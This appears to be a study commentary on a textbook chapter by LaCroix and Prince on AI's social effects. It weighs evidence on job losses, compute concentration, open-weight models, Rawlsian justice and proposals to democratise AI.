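In Problem 21.10, LaCroix and Prince propose three tests for a forecast: it should be specific enough for people to know when it is wrong, take account of cognitive biases, and let people update their beliefs rationally. The range of 10 to 800 million job losses does poorly on the first test because its upper end is 80 times its lower end, so almost any outcome would fit. Even in 2031 nobody will be able to check it properly, because statistical offices do not count how many people lost their jobs to machines.

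One source of bias is that McKinsey advises companies on automation, which gives it a commercial reason to find the subject important. Another, which affects everyone, is that people can picture the clerk who loses a job more easily than a job that does not exist yet. The forecast does better on updating, since its assumptions about adoption are explicit. In 2023, after the arrival of ChatGPT, the institute moved its midpoint for automating half of all work activities earlier by about ten years. But it gave no probabilities for its scenarios, so it is hard to say how much new evidence should change anyone's mind. A forecast that passed all three tests might give a 60% chance that the United States will employ fewer programmers under 25 in 2030 than in 2022.

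### Keynes and the temporary phase

LaCroix and Prince contrast these forecasts with John Maynard Keynes's description of technological unemployment as a "temporary phase of maladjustment" in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930). He used the term for unemployment that arises because people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. Keynes also expected that within a century people might work only 15 hours a week, and he welcomed this. His essay therefore gives little support to the view that technology leaves the amount of work unchanged.

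LaCroix and Prince give two reasons why job losses may be temporary. Higher productivity makes people richer, so they buy more, and new technologies create new kinds of jobs. The first is easiest to see within one industry. Suppose productivity rises by a small percentage *g*, prices fall by the same percentage, and each 1% fall in price raises sales by *ε*%. Then:

change in employment ≈ (*ε* − 1) × *g*

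If productivity rises by 10%, employment grows by about 5% when the price elasticity of demand, *ε*, is 1.5 and falls by about 5% when it is 0.5. The economist James Bessen has shown that the number of American weavers grew during the nineteenth century, although machines replaced 98% of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth. People had owned very few clothes and bought many more when prices fell. Once they had plenty of clothes, further automation cut jobs.

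Displaced workers can still find jobs in other industries if customers spend their savings there. This may not happen if the gains go mostly to people who spend little of them, or if the new jobs are in the wrong place or need skills that the workers don't have. The argument that technology creates new kinds of jobs is weaker for AI, because machines may learn the new tasks as quickly as people do.

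Temporary disruption can also last a long time. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Later gains would have been little comfort to a hand-loom weaver who lost his living in 1820. LaCroix and Prince are therefore right that workers may need new social programmes even if total employment recovers.

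### Which workers are at risk

LaCroix and Prince cite Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne as pessimists about unemployment. In *The Future of Employment*, which first appeared in 2013, Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine learning experts judged whether computers could do the work of each of 70 occupations, and an algorithm extended those judgements to 702. They did not predict how many jobs employers would automate. A 2016 study for the OECD, which looked at individual workers' tasks instead of whole occupations, put only 9% of American jobs at high risk.

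Frey and Osborne found that the risk was highest in badly paid jobs that needed little education. Prince likewise writes in section 1.4 of the textbook that automation will disproportionately affect "lower-paid workers with fewer skills". Language models have made this less likely to hold in general. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues found that better-paid occupations tended to have more tasks that such models could speed up. Speeding up a lawyer's work does not necessarily put the lawyer out of a job, and low-paid workers have smaller savings to fall back on. Still, a cleaner now seems safer from AI than a junior programmer. Prince also says in the same paragraph that "we simply do not know" what large-scale adoption will do, and that statement has held up better than his prediction about lower-paid workers.

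### What the payroll data can attribute to AI

The most prominent evidence of harm so far concerns young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. After late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations had no similar fall. The study compared workers within the same firm, so a general slump at technology companies cannot explain the result.

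For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Using chatbots had no significant effect on either, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. An average over all ages can hide a fall in employment among the youngest workers, and a survey of people with jobs is a poor way to find people who weren't hired. The Danish data end in 2024, before AI agents could do long office tasks on their own. American employers can also dismiss workers more easily than Danish ones, although that matters less if employment falls because employers hire fewer people.

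Other things besides AI could have reduced the hiring of young office workers in these years. Technology companies hired far too many people in 2021, interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and firms that had got used to remote work could move jobs abroad. The slowdown also began before most companies had done much with AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues address some of these rival explanations, but not everything that might particularly affect junior staff in exposed occupations. Their 13% figure is also relative, so it doesn't show how many jobs AI has destroyed. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) says that AI's disruption of the workforce has "moved from prediction to reality, hitting young workers first". That may well be right about young workers, but the data only make AI the most likely explanation of a pattern and don't measure its effect on total employment.

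A more convincing study would compare hiring at similar firms before and after some of them adopted AI, ideally where the order of adoption was close to random. Meanwhile, governments that want to help should consider that the likely losers include graduates who never get a first job. The usual programmes for displaced labour, redundancy pay and retraining for dismissed workers, would not help these graduates, who would also never build up the skills that older colleagues may be losing.

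## Counts of papers, computing power and models as evidence on concentration of power

When software takes over work that people did for wages, some of the money may go to the companies that own the software. LaCroix and Prince turn to those companies in the last item on their list, where they argue as follows:

1. Larger networks need more data and more computing power, or compute, for training.
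2. Small companies and start-ups may be unable to afford this, and so unable to compete with large technology companies.
3. The large companies' gains pay for the next, larger model.
4. As this repeats, wealth and power gather in the hands of a few corporations.
5. On many views of justice, including that of the philosopher John Rawls, such concentration is unjust.

They call this a feedback loop but don't state the third step, and without that step they have described only a high price of entry.

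In section 1.4, Prince writes more bluntly that the most powerful companies are investing in AI because they expect "enormous profits", not out of benevolence. He says deep learning, "like any advanced technology", will probably concentrate power in the few organisations that control it. In his paragraph on existential risk, he adds that even in the best case, systems more capable than people will put "vast power in the hands of the owners". This last claim depends on what the systems can do, not on what they cost to train. The remark about any advanced technology is too strong, since the personal computer gave small firms tools that only large ones could previously afford.

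### What Ahmed and Wahed measured

The only data LaCroix and Prince cite come from *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020). Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019, and treated 2012 as the turning point. That year, a neural network trained on graphics chips unexpectedly won ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in pictures, and researchers rushed to use the same method.

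To estimate what would have happened otherwise, they compared ten AI conferences with 47 conferences in other areas of computer science. For each AI conference they built a "synthetic" twin, a weighted mix of the other conferences that matched its record before 2012. The estimated effect is the average difference between the number of papers a group actually published from 2012 on and the number predicted from the twin.

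| Group | Average papers per conference per year (all 57) | Change at AI conferences | Change if co-authors split the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | 23 | +44 | +22 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | 67 | +40 | +18 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | 35 | no clear change | −6 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | 32 | no clear change | −6 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 20 | −14 | −12 |
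| Universities ranked 301–500 | 22 | −6 | −7 |

The two columns of changes differ because a paper by a Google researcher and a Stanford professor counts in full for both groups in the first column but is split between them in the second. Firms gained mostly through such partnerships. They published about 8 more papers a year per conference on their own and 41 more with universities, including 26 with the top 50 universities.

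The pattern survived several checks. Ahmed and Wahed found no effect when they treated 2009 as the year of the breakthrough, or when they ran the same test on software engineering conferences. They acknowledge that firms may have moved researchers into AI from other fields, which would exaggerate the later effects.

Ahmed and Wahed's explanation, unequal access to compute, is less well supported than the pattern they found. The events of 2012 also made AI researchers commercially valuable, and firms could outbid universities for them. Their measure of compute is a single figure for each year, so it cannot separate the effect of compute from that of anything else that grew over the same period. Their analysis of abstracts is more helpful because it shows that lower-ranked universities wrote more about older methods and computational cost, and less about graphics chips.

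Later evidence is mixed. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, by Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, found that purely academic teams had become rarer in the topics that need the most compute. But *Resource Democratization*, a survey of more than 500 people by Gelles and colleagues (2024), found more concern about talent and data than about compute, except among researchers who already used a lot of compute.

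### From papers to wealth and power

Even a perfect count of papers would be weak evidence for LaCroix and Prince's conclusion. A firm that publishes gives its ideas to its rivals, so a laboratory that stopped publishing could become more powerful while its share of papers fell. Forty-six firms is also a fairly large group for power to be concentrated in. When Ahmed and Wahed left out the ten largest technology companies, the remaining firms still gained about 20 papers a year per conference. The count does show who has the most say in the direction of published research. Microsoft had more papers at the AI conferences than all of America's historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges together.

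Stock market values come closer to measuring wealth. *Market Actors* values seven American technology companies at $22 trillion, about 19% of the $115 trillion total for listed companies worldwide. But pension funds and millions of small investors own shares in these companies, so the figure measures the size of the firms better than the wealth of individuals. To assess political power, a researcher would have to look at lobbying, campaign donations and how far governments depend on particular suppliers, and LaCroix and Prince cite nothing on these.

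### Who owns the chips and who trains the models

The first step of the loop is well supported. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest language-model training runs grows four to five times a year, although data on closed models are scarce after early 2025.

Ownership of the chips has also become more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The data omit some owners and compare chips by their top speed, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

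The companies with the most chips, however, do not necessarily have the best models. OpenAI and Anthropic began as start-ups and still get almost all their compute from cloud companies. OpenAI used perhaps 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic have trained stronger models than Meta or Amazon. LaCroix and Prince's second step is therefore too pessimistic about start-ups, or at least about those that can raise tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI's president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Much of this money goes to the large cloud companies, some of which also own stakes in the start-ups, so an established firm can profit from a start-up that trains better models than it does.

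The unstated third step, that gains fund the next model, now has some support. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which helped it rent more compute. User data may create a similar loop. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could train directly on feedback from their users, an advantage that would grow with the number of customers.

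Established companies still get much of the money they spend on AI from older businesses such as advertising. Capital spending by the companies that own most of the chips has been growing by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI, and now takes up most of their operating profits. Few other companies could spend this much on AI before knowing whether they will earn it back.

Whether the loop concentrates compute depends on relative growth. If the leaders' compute grows by a factor *g* each year and the world's by a factor *w*, then:

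leaders' share after *t* years = share today × (*g*/*w*)ᵗ

OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, and the world's grew about threefold. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that two companies start with 20% of the world's compute between them and keep growing at OpenAI's rate while the world total keeps growing threefold a year. They would have 40% after about two and a half years and more than 80% after five. These rates cannot last, because companies that already use most of the world's compute can expand only as fast as the industry makes chips, and spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

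### Falling prices and open-weight models

AI of a given ability becomes much cheaper to use over time. Interconnects notes that the cost of a task drops dramatically once a freely licensed model can do it. A small company can therefore afford AI that was once too expensive for it, but training the best model keeps getting more expensive.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, are more direct evidence against the loop. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured their lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an even shorter lag of 71 days at its release in 2024.

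Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* reports four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. All these comparisons leave out models that closed laboratories have built but not released, so the lag behind the best existing model is probably longer.

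Open models that trail the leaders by only a short time limit what the leaders can charge, because few customers will pay a large premium for a task that a three-month-old open model does equally well. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model cost half as much at launch as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On one index, Opus was the only model ahead of it. The Chinese developers' success also counts against the theory that compute decides everything, since they make the best open models although Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute. They may rent more abroad.

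Yet most strong open models come from large or well-funded companies too. Amazon and Meta are among the five companies that own most of the chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte each, they would fill about 38 H100s, standard Nvidia AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory. A small clinic that wants to use the model will probably rent it from a cloud company, possibly one of the same five.

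The clinic benefits because it can change suppliers and nobody can take back weights that it has downloaded. But it has no say in what Moonshot trains next, or whether Moonshot publishes it. Open weights therefore spread the use of AI and some of the profit much more widely than control over its development. Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

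A three-month lag also matters more for some purposes than for others. It hardly affects a translator. But if the leading system could greatly speed up the design of its successor, its owner might turn a three-month lead into a much longer one, and Prince's worry about vast power would still apply despite the success of open models.

### Which part of Rawls the argument needs

LaCroix and Prince support their claim about injustice with a single reference to Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Two of his ideas could be relevant, and they lead to different conclusions.

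The difference principle permits inequalities of income and wealth only if they benefit the worst-off people as much as possible, so it does not rule out concentration as such. Suppose a cleaner earns $20,000 and a shareholder $100,000 under one set of economic rules, while the cleaner earns $25,000 and the shareholder $10 million under another. If these are the only options and the cleaner is among the worst off, the second set is better under the difference principle. To use the principle against AI companies, LaCroix and Prince would have to show that some less concentrated arrangement would leave people like the cleaner better off. That is an empirical claim, and cheap AI might be evidence against it.

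The fair value of political liberty is a stricter requirement. Rawls thought an equal right to vote and stand for office was insufficient if the rich can buy much more influence. He thought people with similar talent and motivation should have roughly equal chances of affecting policy and holding office, whatever their wealth. He gave the basic liberties priority over economic gains, so a higher wage could not compensate the cleaner for losing this equality. The second arrangement is therefore unjust if the shareholder can use the $10 million to write the rules for the AI industry.

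To support their sentence about wealth and power, LaCroix and Prince mainly need this requirement and evidence that AI companies are turning money into political influence. Rawls's later work also points to a more demanding remedy than they consider. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), he argued for spreading ownership of productive property widely, partly to stop a small group from controlling politics.

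Robert Nozick, by contrast, argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), partly a reply to Rawls, that a fortune is just if it came from fair acquisition and voluntary exchange. His followers would not object to the size of an AI company, though they might ask whether it acquired its training data fairly.

### Democratising AI

LaCroix and Prince report the remedy of democratising AI through open source and open science. Democratising AI can mean letting more people build it, use it, profit from it or make decisions about it. Free tools help far more with the first two aims than with the others.

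These counts are limited evidence on the concentration of power. Google released its deep learning software TensorFlow for free in 2015, and Facebook soon followed with PyTorch. Ahmed and Wahed found that the large firms' lead in publications grew most from 2016 onwards, when anyone could download these tools. Researchers still had to pay for chips, so Ahmed and Wahed suggest that governments may need to provide a "national research cloud", which would at least address the cause they identify, unequal access to computing power.

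Problem 21.11 refers students to Himmelreich's *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), which opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. Among other objections, Himmelreich argues that such participation would duplicate the work of existing institutions and use a lot of resources. A medicines regulator, for instance, already answers to an elected government, and the people with time to attend extra meetings about diagnostic software may not be typical patients. Himmelreich's objections therefore apply much better to the participatory methods that LaCroix and Prince recommend at the end of the chapter than to the open-source remedy in section 21.3, which they hardly address.

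There are good replies to Himmelreich. Existing institutions can stand in for public participation only if they are reasonably independent of the companies, and people worried about concentrated power doubt that they are. Companies also make many important decisions, such as which abilities to train into a model, before any regulator sees the product. Some philosophers therefore want these decisions to be made democratically inside the companies. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to the sceptics more generally in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identifying eight arguments against democratisation that they consider plausible but mistaken. Himmelreich's point about duplication seems strongest where a competent regulator exists and weakest for general-purpose models, which often fall between regulators.

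LaCroix and Prince warn that the more open a system is, the more easily people can use it in bad faith, but they say this in their section on fraud, not in the one on power. Software developers often publish the code that repairs a security flaw before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an example from October 2026 in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned such repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

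Developers can try to limit misuse by releasing models in stages, which *Democratising AI* discusses for tools such as drug-discovery software that can also find poisons. They can also remove a dangerous ability before release. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, described how Moonshot deliberately reduced that model's skill at writing attacks before publishing the weights. Both approaches involve a collective action problem, because one company's caution achieves little if a rival publishes an equally capable model without similar precautions. Removal also may not be permanent, since anyone with the weights and enough compute can train the model further.
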